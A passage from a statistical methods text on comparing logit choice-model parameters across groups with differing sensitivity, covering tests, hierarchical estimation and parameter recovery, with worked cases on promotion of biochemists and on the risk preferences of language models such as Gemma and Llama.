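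### Testing for equal preferences when sensitivity may differ

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere worked out the standard test in 1993. It relies on the fact that if two groups have the same preferences, every coefficient in one group is, apart from sampling error, the same multiple of its counterpart in the other. That multiple is the ratio of the two groups' sensitivities. If we plot one group's coefficients against the other's, the points lie along a straight line through the origin.

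The first step is the test that rejected shared preferences in Croissant's comparison of power-plant managers. It compares a pooled model with separate models for each group. In the pooled model, the two groups share their weights, but one group's sensitivity s is fixed at 1 and the other's is estimated. With K coefficients per group, the pooled model has K + 1 parameters and the separate models have 2K in total, so the test has K − 1 degrees of freedom. If the pooled model fits much worse, the groups have different preferences, and the procedure stops because their sensitivities multiply different utilities and have no common unit. If the pooled model fits about as well, the second step tests whether the two sensitivities are equal, with one degree of freedom.

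However, failing to reject equal preferences may mean very little if one group chooses almost at random. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, used a survey in which 318 people chose between conservation packages meant to offset a project's ecological damage. They tested the 68 people who seemed to have answered at random against the other 250. The separate models have a combined log-likelihood of −1,734.5, and the pooled model with a free relative sensitivity reaches −1,738.7. The test statistic is 8.3 with four degrees of freedom (p = 0.08), so the test does not reject equal preferences at the 5% level, even though the 250 have clear preferences and the 68 have no detectable ones. The estimated relative sensitivity of the 68 is practically zero, and at s = 0 the model predicts random choice whatever the weights are.

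Davis and colleagues admit that few analysts would be fooled by such an extreme case, so they also simulated a subtler one. Two groups each made 5,000 choices among three options with four features. One group cared about all four features, and the other, which was noisier, cared about only two. The first step of the test gave a statistic of 0.02 (p = 0.9995). If the noisier group had shared the other group's preferences, its coefficients on the two features it ignored would have been about 0.03 instead of zero. Their standard errors were roughly 0.06, so even 5,000 choices per group were too few to detect the difference. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the relative sensitivity and the rescaled coefficients for every group. Testing whether the noisier group's answers differ from random choice would also be useful.

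### Male and female biochemists

Sociologists know the problem from regressions where the outcome is an event rather than a choice among options. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) analysed promotion to associate professor among 301 male and 177 female biochemists at American universities. It modelled the log-odds of promotion in a given year separately for each sex.

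| Predictor | Men | Women | Women's coefficient / men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years as assistant professor | 1.909 | 1.408 | 0.74 |
| Years squared | −0.143 | −0.096 | 0.67 |
| Selectivity of undergraduate college | 0.216 | 0.055 | 0.25 |
| Articles published | 0.074 | 0.034 | 0.46 |
| Prestige of department | −0.431 | −0.371 | 0.86 |

The coefficient on articles differs significantly between the sexes, with a test statistic of 5.37, above the threshold of 3.84. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that each additional article raises a man's odds of promotion by 7.6% and a woman's by 3.5%, which suggests that universities rewarded men more for the same work.

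But all five coefficients are smaller for women, and Allison saw this as a warning sign. In his model, a scientist is promoted when an underlying propensity, which depends partly on unmeasured influences, crosses a threshold. If these influences vary more among women, all the women's coefficients shrink by the same factor, just as they would if s were lower. He thought greater variation among women was plausible because earlier research had found that their scientific careers varied more than men's.

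His correction is essentially the first step of Swait and Louviere's test. He fitted a model in which men and women share the underlying coefficients but differ in the amount of unmeasured variation. This model shrinks the women's coefficients by 26%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Its log-likelihood is −836.3, compared with −832.7 for the separate models. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 7.1 with four degrees of freedom (p = 0.13), so the test does not reject shared coefficients. Letting the effect of articles also differ by sex raised the log-likelihood only to −835.1, which is not a significant improvement (the statistic is 2.3). A difference in unmeasured variation could therefore explain the apparent difference in rewards.

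That explanation may still be wrong. Allison points out that if every true effect were 40% smaller for women, his test would lead us to attribute the difference to unmeasured variation, however large the sample. He also had to assume that the other four effects were equal to test the effect of articles. Such a test always requires at least one effect to be the same in both groups, and there is no foolproof way to tell from the data which one is.

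Williams (2024), in a handout also titled *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, shows that the same estimates can be interpreted in two ways. Hauser and Andrew had built a model of school careers in which the effects of family background change by a common factor from one stage of education to the next. Williams applied it to the biochemists and got the same log-likelihood as Allison and the same 26% reduction. Under Hauser and Andrew's interpretation, a woman's qualifications count for 26% less, whereas under Allison's they count equally but luck and unmeasured circumstances matter more for women. Only the first interpretation describes unequal treatment, and the promotion records can't be used to choose between them because both models fit equally well.

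A third possible explanation for the sex difference in the handout is that the model uses the wrong formula for articles. Adding the square of the number of articles raises the log-likelihood by 12.4, a large gain for one parameter, and shrinks the sex difference in the effect of articles from −0.038 to −0.005. Additional articles seem to help less once a scientist has many. A straight line fitted to a curve has different slopes for groups on different parts of the curve, so the original difference may have come from fitting a straight line. The same can happen in a choice experiment if the utility formula is wrong and the two groups' answers are informative about different menus.

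Williams treats Allison's correction as a special case of the *heterogeneous choice model*, which divides the weighted sum of predictors by an error spread that can depend on measured characteristics, such as menu length or the respondent's age in a choice experiment. This model is more flexible, but comparing groups still requires an assumption about which effects they share. Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, conclude that such restrictions only move the assumptions from one part of the model to another. Models with different restrictions can fit equally well but give very different estimates, and they note that Williams made similar comments in 2009 based on simulations.

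### When the outcome itself is of interest

Kuha and Mills also think the warning about comparing groups is usually misplaced. Promotion is a real event, and we may want to know how its odds change with each article for men and for women. The ordinary coefficients measure this without reference to a hidden propensity. Kuha and Mills examined 84 papers that had binary outcomes and cited the literature on this problem. None explicitly distinguished the observed outcome from an underlying variable, and such a variable was arguably of interest in only 17% of them.

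However, they list choice between products as an exception, because the underlying variable there is a difference in utility, which economists care about. Their argument therefore helps a researcher forecast how often two groups will gamble, but not determine which group is more risk averse.

For a forecast, predicted probabilities are the natural quantity to compare. *Group comparisons in logit and probit using predicted probabilities* (Long, 2009) compares them for the same biochemists, with the number of articles as the only predictor. With 15 articles, a man's yearly chance of promotion is 0.23 and a woman's is 0.14, a significant difference. The gap is under two percentage points and not significant with 7 articles, but about 45 points with about 40 articles. These probabilities do not depend on the error variance that the software assumes, so they can be compared without assuming that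 any coefficient is equal across groups. However, the comparison has no single answer, because the gap varies with the number of articles and, in larger models, with every other predictor.

*Logistic regression* (Mood, 2017) explains why effects on probability are more stable than logit coefficients. A logit coefficient is roughly the average effect on the probability divided by the variance in the outcome the model leaves unexplained. Suppose half the sample has the outcome, so its variance is 0.25, and a one-unit change in a predictor raises its probability by 10 percentage points on average. The coefficient is about 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 if the model explains almost none of the variance, and 0.1/0.125 = 0.8 if it explains half. Adding a strong predictor unrelated to the first can therefore double the first one's coefficient while hardly changing its average effect on the probability.

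### A worked case with two language models

Two of the language models Buchanan and Foster study are a good test of these remedies because their sensitivities differ so much. Buchanan and Foster estimate the parameters from the models' internal scores for the two answers. Risk aversion here is the size of the penalty on a portfolio's average squared return, with returns in percentages. Google's Gemma 4 31B has a sensitivity s of 1.482 and risk aversion of 0.0045, while Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B has an s of 0.039 and risk aversion of 0.0091.

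The raw coefficient on squared return is the product of risk aversion and sensitivity, or 0.0066 for Gemma and 0.00035 for Llama. Gemma's is about 19 times as large, even though Llama is twice as risk averse, because Gemma's sensitivity is 38 times Llama's.

The most direct solution is to compare *ratios of coefficients*. Dividing the coefficient on squared return by the coefficient on expected return cancels s, as in willingness-to-pay estimates, and recovers the risk-aversion estimates. This method assumes that s multiplies both features equally within a group, and the coefficient on expected return must be well away from zero. The ratio shows that Llama's weight on risk relative to return is twice Gemma's, but not whether Llama puts more weight on risk or less on return.

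*A shared coefficient* restates the same result. If we assume that both models put equal weight on a percentage point of expected return, Gemma is 38 times as sensitive and Llama puts twice as much weight on risk. If we assume that they put equal weight on risk, Gemma is 19 times as sensitive and puts twice as much weight on return. Both versions fit equally well, and with only two features we cannot test either assumption. Allison had five predictors and could at least test whether all five effects were equal. A heterogeneous choice model that includes only the two groups is the same as the shared-coefficient model. It adds information only if we have measured a cause of inconsistency and are confident that it does not also change preferences.

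The difference between groups in *predicted probabilities* can be positive or negative, depending on the menu. The table gives probabilities for three menus, calculated from the published estimates without any bias towards a label. Each portfolio has an expected return and a standard deviation (SD), and the third column gives the risk aversion at which a chooser would be indifferent.

| Safer portfolio | Riskier portfolio | Indifferent at | P(riskier), Gemma | P(riskier), Llama |
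|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, SD 10% | 12%, SD 20% | 0.0167 | over 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 6%, SD 15% | 12%, SD 35% | 0.0054 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 8%, SD 20% | 12%, SD 45% | 0.0023 | 0.005 | 0.39 |

Gemma takes the riskier portfolio more often than Llama on the first two menus. On the third, the additional return is too small to compensate either model for the risk, and Gemma almost never takes the riskier portfolio, while Llama still takes it 39% of the time. Judged on this menu alone, Llama would seem less risk averse. Choice probabilities do not depend on the software's assumption about errors, as Long says, but they do depend on how consistent each group really is. This dependence is desirable in a forecast, but it makes probabilities a poor way to rank risk aversion. The option that a model picks more than half the time is a better guide, because s does not affect it. On the second menu, that option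 is the riskier portfolio for Gemma and the safer one for Llama.

### When people in a group differ in sensitivity

So far each group has had a single s, but some of its members may answer more carefully than others. *Random-coefficient models* allow for differences between people by drawing each person's weights from a distribution. Some versions also draw a sensitivity for each person, which multiplies all of that person's weights. Researchers have used these versions to estimate how much people differ in consistency and how much in taste.

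Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that differences in consistency cannot be separated from differences in people's weights. A very consistent person makes the same choices as one whose weights are all large. A model that lets the weights be correlated across people already allows for differences in consistency, so a separate random sensitivity adds nothing except perhaps a more flexible distribution.

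They demonstrate this with 17,020 choices between two routes by 2,197 people in Denmark. When everyone has the same weights for time and cost, adding a random sensitivity raises the log-likelihood from −11,378.7 to −10,257.3. Despite its size, this gain is weak evidence that people differ in consistency, because letting the two weights vary independently, with lognormal distributions and no random sensitivity, gives −9,462.8. Adding a random sensitivity to that model improves it to −9,326.5, and letting the weights be correlated instead gives −9,326.7. The last two models are mathematically equivalent, and the small gap is simulation error, so their fit can't show whether people differ in consistency or have correlated tastes for time and money.

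The argument is about random differences between people. Hess and Rose do not object to tying sensitivity to something observed, such as a person's group, so the argument does not undermine Swait and Louviere's test. But they warn that even then, the estimated sensitivity may reflect differences in taste that the model leaves out.

### Groups whose members disagree

A single choice model fitted to a whole group treats disagreement between its members as noise. Suppose half the members always take the gamble and half always take the sure sum, whatever the amounts. The group then gambles 50% of the time on every menu. Because this rate does not vary with utility, the fitted sensitivity is zero, even though every member chose consistently. A language model that picks at random would get the same estimate.

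Asking everyone the same question twice distinguishes fixed opinions from random choice. People with fixed opinions give the same answer both times, while random choosers match their first answer only half the time, unless they remember it and repeat it. A single round of answers is not enough because, as McFadden pointed out, one person whose choices vary randomly can produce the same proportions of answers as a population of people with fixed but different opinions.

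Partial disagreement lowers the fitted sensitivity less drastically. Allison gives a formula for people who differ in how strongly they lean towards one answer in general. If these leanings have a spread of σ, measured in units of each person's own noise, all the coefficients are divided by √(1 + σ²). The formula is exact for the probit model with normally distributed leanings and approximate for the logit. With σ = 1 the coefficients fall by 29%, and with σ = 2 by 55%. The fitted s of a human sample can therefore be lower than that of any of its members. Repeated answers from a language model to one fixed prompt contain no disagreement of this kind, so a model with a higher s than the human sample isn't necessarily more consistent than a typical person.

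Ratios do not fully protect against disagreement among group members either. If members differ only in sensitivity, they are all indifferent on the same menus, and so is the group as a whole. This is no longer true when their tastes also differ. Suppose half a group values a gamble at $20 and is consistent, so that each dollar added to the sure sum lowers the log-odds of gambling by 1. The other half values it at $40 but is erratic, so each dollar lowers the log-odds by only 0.1. The average valuation is $30, but the group gambles half the time when the sure sum is about $22. This switching point is close to $20 because the consistent members change their answers sharply there, while the erratic members' answers change only gradually as the sure sum rises.

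Kuha and Mills would not call this an error, because they see every group-level effect as a mixture of individual effects, and two groups may differ simply because their mixtures differ. The $22 is a correct description of how this group behaves, but no member has that valuation. To learn about the members, we need either enough answers from each person to fit a separate model to each, or a hierarchical model that estimates the distribution of preferences across people.

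### What repeated draws from a model can tell us

*How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* reports an experiment in which one person looked at 7,000 pairs of coloured boxes on a screen and tried to click the redder box in each pair. The answers give a detailed picture of this person's errors and show a 60 to 40 lean towards one side of the screen. The researchers caution that the results come from one subject and need confirmation with others. Repeated responses from one language model also come from a single subject, but it is easy to mistake them for responses from many. Ecologists use the term pseudo-replication for treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent units.

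The usual standard error measures only how much the estimate might vary if we sent the same prompts again. It leaves out variation from using different menus or wordings.

Other menus matter because no utility formula is exactly right. If a model chooses a portfolio more often than the formula predicts, all the draws on that menu share the deviation. With m draws per menu, the variance of an estimate is about 1 + (m − 1) × r times what the standard calculation gives, where r is the correlation between draws on the same menu that the choice model does not explain. For most of the commercial models, Buchanan and Foster planned 20 draws on each of 800 menus, counting swapped versions separately, or 16,000 answers. If r were 0.1, the variance would be 2.9 times as large, and the 16,000 answers would give about as much information as 5,500 independent ones. Ten times as many draws per menu would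 raise that only to about 7,700, and no number of draws could raise it above 8,000.

Likelihood-ratio tests have the same weakness. The statistic for a given discrepancy grows in proportion to the number of answers, so with enough answers Swait and Louviere's test will reject equal preferences for practically any two models.

The simplest correction is to cluster the standard errors by menu, as researchers studying people cluster them by person. A bootstrap is another way to account for this clustering. We draw a new set of menus at random from the original set, with replacement, keep all the answers to each, refit the choice model, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting estimates is the standard error. A menu and its swapped version should stay together. If two groups answered the same menus, each round should use the same resampled menus for both,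 so that menu effects common to both groups can cancel.

Clustering by menu doesn't account for wording, which can matter far more. Buchanan and Foster read Gemma's and Llama's scores directly, and the same prompt always gives the same scores, so there are no random draws. The printed standard errors reflect only how badly the utility formula fits from menu to menu. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their chosen menus with a random selection, Llama's risk aversion went from 0.0091 to 0.0096 and Gemma's from 0.0045 to 0.0047. They also gave the models the same choices in two other wordings.

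| Wording | s, Gemma | s, Llama | Risk aversion, Gemma | Risk aversion, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.48 | 0.039 | 0.0045 | 0.0091 |
| Compact table | 1.16 | 0.020 | 0.0044 | 0.0002 |
| Neutral sentences | 1.47 | 0.030 | 0.0050 | 0.0058 |

With the compact table, Llama is almost risk neutral and Gemma is clearly more risk averse. Llama's estimates across the three wordings have a standard deviation of 0.0045, while the printed standard error for the original wording is 0.0004. If we treat the wordings as the sample, Llama's risk aversion exceeds Gemma's by 0.0004 on average, with a standard error of 0.0026. The evidence therefore supports Llama being more risk averse under the original prompt, but not in general. The difference in sensitivity is much more robust, since Gemma's s is 38 to 57 times Llama's in all three wordings.

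Three wordings are too few for a reliable clustered standard error, so it is better to report the estimate for each wording. A researcher who wants to describe a model's preferences across wordings of the question would need a few dozen wordings and would need to resample both the wordings and the menus. For a claim about one prompt and a fixed set of menus, the ordinary standard error from repeated draws is enough. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models, and closely related models from one developer add less information than the same number of unrelated models. To compare models with people, the researcher needs to cluster the human data by person, resample the model data by wording, and include both sources of error in the standard error of the difference.

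## Simulations: whether fitting recovers known parameters

Researchers use simulated choices to check whether fitting recovers the right parameter values, because nobody knows a real person's true loss aversion. In a recovery study, a researcher picks true parameter values, simulates answers to the experiment's actual menus according to the choice model, fits the model to those answers and compares the estimates with the true values. Repeating this several hundred times shows how far the average estimate is from the truth (bias), how much the estimates vary (spread) and whether errors in one parameter are correlated with errors in another.

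The group with rho = 0.52 and s = 1.05 answered two menus 20 times each, choosing between an even chance of $100 and a sure amount, which was $40 in one menu and $30 in the other. With so few menus, we can calculate the probability of every possible data set instead of simulating. All four data sets in this table are ordinary results for this group.

| Gambles in 20, against $40 | Gambles in 20, against $30 | Estimated rho | Estimated s |
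|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.69 |

Over all possible data sets, the median estimate of rho matches the true value of 0.52, but the mean is 0.45. In 11% of data sets, the estimate is zero because the group happens to gamble at least as often against $40 as against $30. About 17% of the estimates are below 0.34, whereas the standard error of 0.09 implies 2.5%. This confirms that low values are much harder to rule out than the standard error suggests.

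Psychologists usually summarise recovery by the correlation between true and estimated values across many simulated people. Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025), in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, note that there is no agreed threshold for good recovery. They cite a proposal of 0.7 but use 0.5, because most parameters of their learning model fall below 0.7 even with clean data. The correlation rises if the researcher simulates a wider range of true values. It also does not detect bias, since estimates that are all 50% too high still correlate perfectly with the true values. For comparing two groups, the bias and spread of the estimates at each group's likely parameter values are more useful.

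Good recovery means that the design can estimate the parameters if the choice model is true, but it is not evidence that people or language models choose that way. The fit would return a lambda and a rho even for a program that followed a rule of thumb, such as rejecting any gamble that could lose more than $15.

### Loss aversion from accepted and rejected gambles

A popular way to measure loss aversion is to ask people to accept or reject a series of even-chance gambles, such as winning $20 or losing $10. In *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, Walasek and Stewart simulated people answering 100 of these gambles, with gains and losses from $2 to $20. Their model had linear utility, so the log-odds of accepting a gamble with gain G and loss L were b + s × (G − lambda × L) / 2, where b is a general tendency to accept or reject, s is sensitivity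 to the gamble's value, and lambda is loss aversion. When the true lambda was 2.25, 30% of the estimates were below 1.99 and another 30% were above 2.62.

The main cause is a trade-off between lambda and b, because a person who rejects many gambles may dislike losses or may be reluctant to gamble at all. Many studies leave b out, which makes the estimates look more precise, but any general reluctance then raises the estimate of lambda. For example, a chooser with lambda = 1, s = 0.4 and b = −1 wants the gain to exceed the loss by $5. They ask for $15 to risk $10, as if lambda were 1.5, and $25 to risk $20, as if lambda were 1.25. A language model that tends to answer "reject" whatever the amounts would look loss averse for the same reason.

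Walasek and Stewart conclude that lambda is unreliable even in impractically large experiments, but their simulations are more encouraging for groups. With a true lambda of 1.26, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21 with 64 answers and 0.07 with 640, about the improvement expected from ten times the data. A language model can easily supply several thousand answers. The warning is therefore most serious for studies that estimate lambda separately for each person from the usual 64 to 256 answers. Walasek and Stewart recommend the share of gambles accepted as a measure, and it is much easier to recover. However, it reflects both lambda and b, and it depends on which gambles the researcher offers.

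Allowing utility to curve also makes lambda and rho hard to separate. If gains and losses share the curvature rho, a person is indifferent when G = lambda^(1/rho) × L. A person with lambda = 2 and rho = 1 is therefore indifferent when the gain is twice the loss, and so is a person with lambda = 1.41 and rho = 0.5. Their choices differ only in how they become more consistent further from indifference, which depends on the exact form of the choice rule. Adding menus without losses would help, because they provide separate evidence about rho.

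Separate curvatures for gains and losses make lambda even harder to interpret. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011) show in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* that the theory can then produce loss aversion without the loss-aversion parameter. For example, if the exponent is 0.6 for gains and 0.8 for losses and lambda is 1, a $20 loss weighs 1.8 times as much as a $20 gain, and a $100 loss weighs 2.5 times as much as a $100 gain. Lambda also depends on the currency unit. In this example, it is 1 in dollars but 0.40 in cents, even though every choice is the same. With a shared curvature, lambda is the same in any unit.

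### Borrowing information from other people

When each person gives few answers, one remedy is to fit everyone together. A *hierarchical* model assumes that people's parameters come from a common distribution, for example one with an average lambda of 1.5 and some spread, and estimates this distribution along with each person's parameters. The less informative a person's answers are, the further their estimate moves from their own best fit towards the average. This is called shrinkage.

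The Bayesian version treats the common distribution as a prior and multiplies it by the likelihood of the person's answers. The result, called the posterior, gives the relative plausibility of each parameter value. Nilsson and colleagues found that these hierarchical estimates were somewhat more accurate and less variable than maximum likelihood estimates made for one person at a time. But Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, point out that the simulated people in that comparison all had the same parameters. Pulling each person's estimate towards the group average was therefore bound to help.

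Murphy and ten Brincke (2018), in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, use the distribution of parameters in the population to choose between values that fit a person's choices about equally well. They report significantly more reliable individual estimates than other common methods give. In our earlier example, gamma values of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 fit the choices equally well. If most people have a gamma near 0.6, that is a sensible guess for this group too, but it is not evidence that this group distorts probabilities as much as most people do.

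Scheibehenne and Pachur tested hierarchical fitting on real choices. In two sessions a week apart, 64 people each chose between 138 pairs of gambles. In the prospect-theory fit, the posterior values of the group's average utility exponent and average sensitivity were correlated at −0.92. When parameters trade off this strongly, each person's values are poorly determined, so a hierarchical model shrinks them a lot toward the group average.

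The shrinkage removed some real differences between people. In a rival model of risky choice called transfer of attention exchange, sensitivities from separate fits correlated at 0.74 between the two sessions, a week apart, but those from hierarchical fits correlated at only 0.29. The hierarchical estimates did change less in absolute terms between sessions, and they predicted a person's later choices better when fitted to only a tenth of the first session's answers. Hierarchical fitting therefore helps when each person has given few answers, but with 138 answers per person it can discard information in those answers.

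### Priors or better menus

Samuel Gershman proposed in 2016 that researchers take the prior from the parameter estimates of an earlier data set. Spektor and Kellen tested this *empirical prior* with simulated accept-or-reject gambles. They built one prior from people who had seen gains up to $40 and losses up to $20, and another from people who had seen gains up to $20 and losses up to $40. The first group was mostly loss averse, while the second weighted gains slightly more than losses. They then simulated 1,000 people from each distribution and fitted the simulated choices with each prior and with a flat prior, which treats all permitted values as equally likely. The table shows the results for simulated people from the loss-averse distribution who answered the original gambles. The r² columns show how much of the variation in true values the estimates capture.

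| Prior used in the fit | r² for lambda | r² for rho | r² for s | 95% intervals that contain the true lambda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 66% |
| From the other group | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 31% |
| Flat | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 78% |

Both empirical priors ranked people by lambda better than the flat prior did, but no prior could recover who was more consistent. The wrong prior ranked people by lambda nearly as well as the right one, but its intervals for lambda usually did not contain the true value. When comparing groups, this error is more worrying than a poor ranking, because a prior can shift a whole group's estimates while barely changing their order.

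Spektor and Kellen attribute the poor recovery to uninformative menus, but the 66% coverage under the matching prior is weaker evidence for this than it seems. When simulated people are drawn from the prior itself, correctly computed 95% Bayesian intervals contain the true value 95% of the time on average, however uninformative the menus are. The 66% figure therefore suggests that the computation also went wrong, perhaps in the approximate method used to sample the posterior. The near-zero r² for s is easier to attribute to the design, because a single set of 64 even-chance gambles can hardly separate s from rho.

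They also tried improving the experiment, though only for a learning task, in which simulated people made 100 choices between two options with unknown chances of a reward. Doubling the number of choices raised the r² for s from 0.52 to 0.62. Keeping 100 choices but also showing the result of the option not chosen raised it to 0.64. With 2,000 choices, the 95% interval for s still covered a third of its permitted range on average, so some parameters remain hard to estimate even in a better experiment.

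Researchers who favour priors can reasonably reply that restricting a model, for instance by fixing gains and losses to the same curvature, in effect imposes a very rigid prior. Balcombe and Fraser (2025), in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods*, observe that most studies use such restrictions to make prospect theory manageable, with little or no justification. Hierarchical fitting lets them relax the restrictions within limits. When they let consistency differ between types of menu, choices among gains were more predictable than choices involving losses. A model that assumes the same s for all types of menu would miss this difference, and its estimate of lambda could be less accurate. They also warn against priors so tight that the estimates merely repeat them.

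Borrowing information from similar people is sensible when the menus can determine the parameters but each person answers only a few of them. When the menus can't, only new menus will help. A language model can answer as many menus as the researcher likes, so there is little reason to fill gaps in its data with a prior from human studies. Using such a prior would also assume some of the similarity between the model and people that the comparison is meant to test.

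### Checking the menus in advance

Researchers can check menus in advance by computing how much the predicted choices change with each parameter. In our example, raising rho from 0.52 to 0.57 with s fixed changes the predicted share of choices for the gamble by less than one percentage point when the alternative is a sure $40, but raises it by nine points when the alternative is $30. Nearly all the direct evidence about rho therefore comes from the $30 menu, while the $40 menu mainly helps to determine s.

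We earlier suggested adding a menu with a sure $10. Twenty answers to it would cut the expected standard error of rho from 0.09 to 0.045. Reaching 0.045 with only the two original menus would take about 155 answers in total, compared with 60 when the new menu is included. These figures hold near rho = 0.52 and s = 1.05. For a group with other values, a different menu might improve the estimate more.

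Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020), in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, show that the best menus depend strongly on the true parameter values. They drew 200 menus at random from a set of 1,000 and simulated choosers with rho at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and the other parameters fixed. The estimates were most precise for 0.8 and least precise for 0.2, because changes in a low rho barely affected the predicted choices. They then picked the 200 menus for which the predicted choices were most sensitive to rho at low values. This made the estimates more precise for 0.2 and especially for 0.5, but slightly less precise for 0.8.

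When people and a language model have very different preference parameters, a good compromise is to calculate the expected precision at several plausible parameter values for each group, choose menus that give acceptable precision at all of them, and then run the full recovery study on those menus.

### How a shared prior distorts group differences

Suppose a researcher fits people and a language model under the same prior for lambda, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If all the distributions are roughly normal, the prior moves an estimate with a standard error of 0.5 halfway to 1.5. If the true values are 1 and 2 and both groups' estimates have that standard error, the fitted values will be 1.25 and 1.75 on average, which is half the true difference between the groups.

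A shared prior can also create a difference between the groups. Suppose both have a lambda of 2.5, but the language model has answered so often that its standard error is only 0.1, while the standard error for the people is 0.5. The language model's estimate shrinks only to about 2.46, and the people's shrinks to 2.0. The language model then looks more loss averse only because the researcher has more data on it. Individual estimates can have this problem even if the human sample is large, because averaging 300 people's estimates that have all been shrunk towards 1.5 does not undo the shrinkage.

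It is better to give each group its own mean in the hierarchical model and estimate the difference between the means directly. A researcher can test the whole procedure by simulating two groups with identical preferences but different sensitivities and numbers of answers. If the analysis finds a difference in much more than 5% of these simulations, finding one in the real data is weak evidence that the groups' preferences differ. Simulating groups whose preferences do differ then shows how often the analysis would detect the difference.

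### Searches that stop at different peaks

A recovery study assumes that the program finds the highest point of the likelihood surface, but it often fails to do so for models whose parameters vary from person to person. In the documentation for the R package *logitr*, Helveston (2022) fits one such model, a mixed logit with most tastes measured directly in dollars, to 2,412 yogurt purchases by 100 households. The first five runs, each from a random starting point, ended at log-likelihoods between −1250.9 and −1342.0. The program reported normal convergence or a similar ordinary stop for all five, yet two of the next five runs found a better solution at −1239.3.

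With the same model expressed in units of utility, only one start in ten reached −1239.3. If each start has a one-in-ten chance of finding the highest peak, ten starts will all miss it 35% of the time, and bringing that risk below 1% takes 44 starts. Models without variation between people were much easier to fit, and all ten starts of the corresponding yogurt model gave the same answer.

These gaps are large enough to invalidate a comparison. Stopping at −1250.9 instead of −1239.3 changes a likelihood-ratio statistic by 23, while the threshold for one restriction is 3.84. If the pooled model stops at a lower peak, two groups with the same preferences can seem to differ. If one of the separate models stops at a lower peak, a real difference can go undetected, or the statistic can turn negative, which is impossible if every search finds the highest peak. Researchers should report how many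 starts they used and how many reached the best value. The recovery study should use the same starting rule as the real analysis, because starting from the true values would hide the problem.

### A few careless answers

People sometimes click without reading, and a language model may occasionally misread a menu. Such answers distort the estimate of s most on easy menus. Suppose a group has s = 1 and answers 5% of questions at random. On a menu where the utility difference is 5, it would pick the better option 99.3% of the time without the random answers and 96.9% with them, which implies s = 0.69. On a hard menu with a difference of 0.5, the same rate of random answers implies s = 0.95. A single fitted s cannot match both values, and the estimated preference parameters may shift to compensate.

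Guo and colleagues used simulations to measure how much random answers harm parameter recovery in a learning task and in choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. When they replaced up to 25% of the answers with random ones, recovery of s worsened the most. In the payment task, the estimated discount rate, which measures impatience, still correlated at about 0.6 with its true value when a quarter of the answers were random.

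The simulations also compared two groups' learning rates, meaning how quickly people adjust their expectations after each result. With clean data, maximum likelihood detected a medium-sized difference in 93% of simulations at a strict significance level of 0.001. With 5% random answers, it detected the difference in 9%. Random answers plausibly make differences harder to detect, but the size of this drop is hard to take at face value because the detection rate for a large difference was even lower, at 4%.

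One remedy is a *lapse model*, which assumes that the chooser answers at random with probability e. The probability of a choice becomes (1 − e) times the logit probability plus e/2, so even a strange answer has a probability of at least e/2. With 5% random answers, this model detected the medium difference in 48% of simulations. But e and s can compensate for each other. In the payment task, the estimate of e was 7.7% even when no answers were random.

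Guo and colleagues prefer to maximise a function that penalises unlikely answers less. Under the usual log-likelihood, an answer with a 1% chance under the model subtracts 4.6 points. Under one of their alternatives it subtracts 3.0, while the penalty for an answer with a 50% chance is about the same under both. This method gave the best overall recovery with 5% random answers, though the lapse model was better at detecting the medium difference. Because the method doesn't maximise the ordinary likelihood, the usual standard errors and likelihood-ratio tests need correction. If only one group answers carelessly, fitting both groups with and without a lapse term shows whether the difference in their preference parameters depends on those careless answers.

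## Experiments on risky choice in people and language models

Most experiments on risky choice in language models fit prospect theory, which separates three reasons for turning down a gamble. A chooser may value each extra dollar less than the one before, weigh losses more heavily than gains, or distort the stated odds. Each reason has its own parameter, choice sensitivity adds a fourth, and estimating all four requires varied menus. Some well-known comparisons used too few different menus, and their estimates change a lot when one fits a slightly different formula to the same answers.

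### Prospect theory in full

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979. These experiments set the reference point at zero, so a gain of x has value x^rho and a loss of x has value −lambda × x^rho. The weighting formula from the first section, with parameter gamma, converts each stated probability p into a decision weight w(p).

A gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing has utility w(p) × (value of x). If both outcomes are gains or both are losses, the chooser is certain to gain or lose at least the smaller amount, y, so the weight applies only to the difference in value, and utility is the value of y plus w(p) × (value of x − value of y). In a mixed gamble, which has a gain and a loss, each outcome's value is multiplied by the weight of its own probability. The logit rule, with sensitivity s, then turns utilities into choice probabilities.

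Suppose a chooser with rho = 0.88 and gamma = 0.6 is offered either an 80% chance of $5,000 or a sure $3,500. If money is measured in units of $5,000, the gamble has utility 0.60 and the sure sum 0.73, so the chooser prefers the sure sum even though the gamble pays $4,000 on average. If both options are losses, the utilities become −0.60 × lambda and −0.73 × lambda, so the chooser prefers to gamble, and lambda affects only how strong that preference is.

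### Three pairs of gambles

The comparison of 20 language models with 360 Americans by Ge and colleagues rests on three pairs of options.

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for sure | $4,000 and $3,500 |
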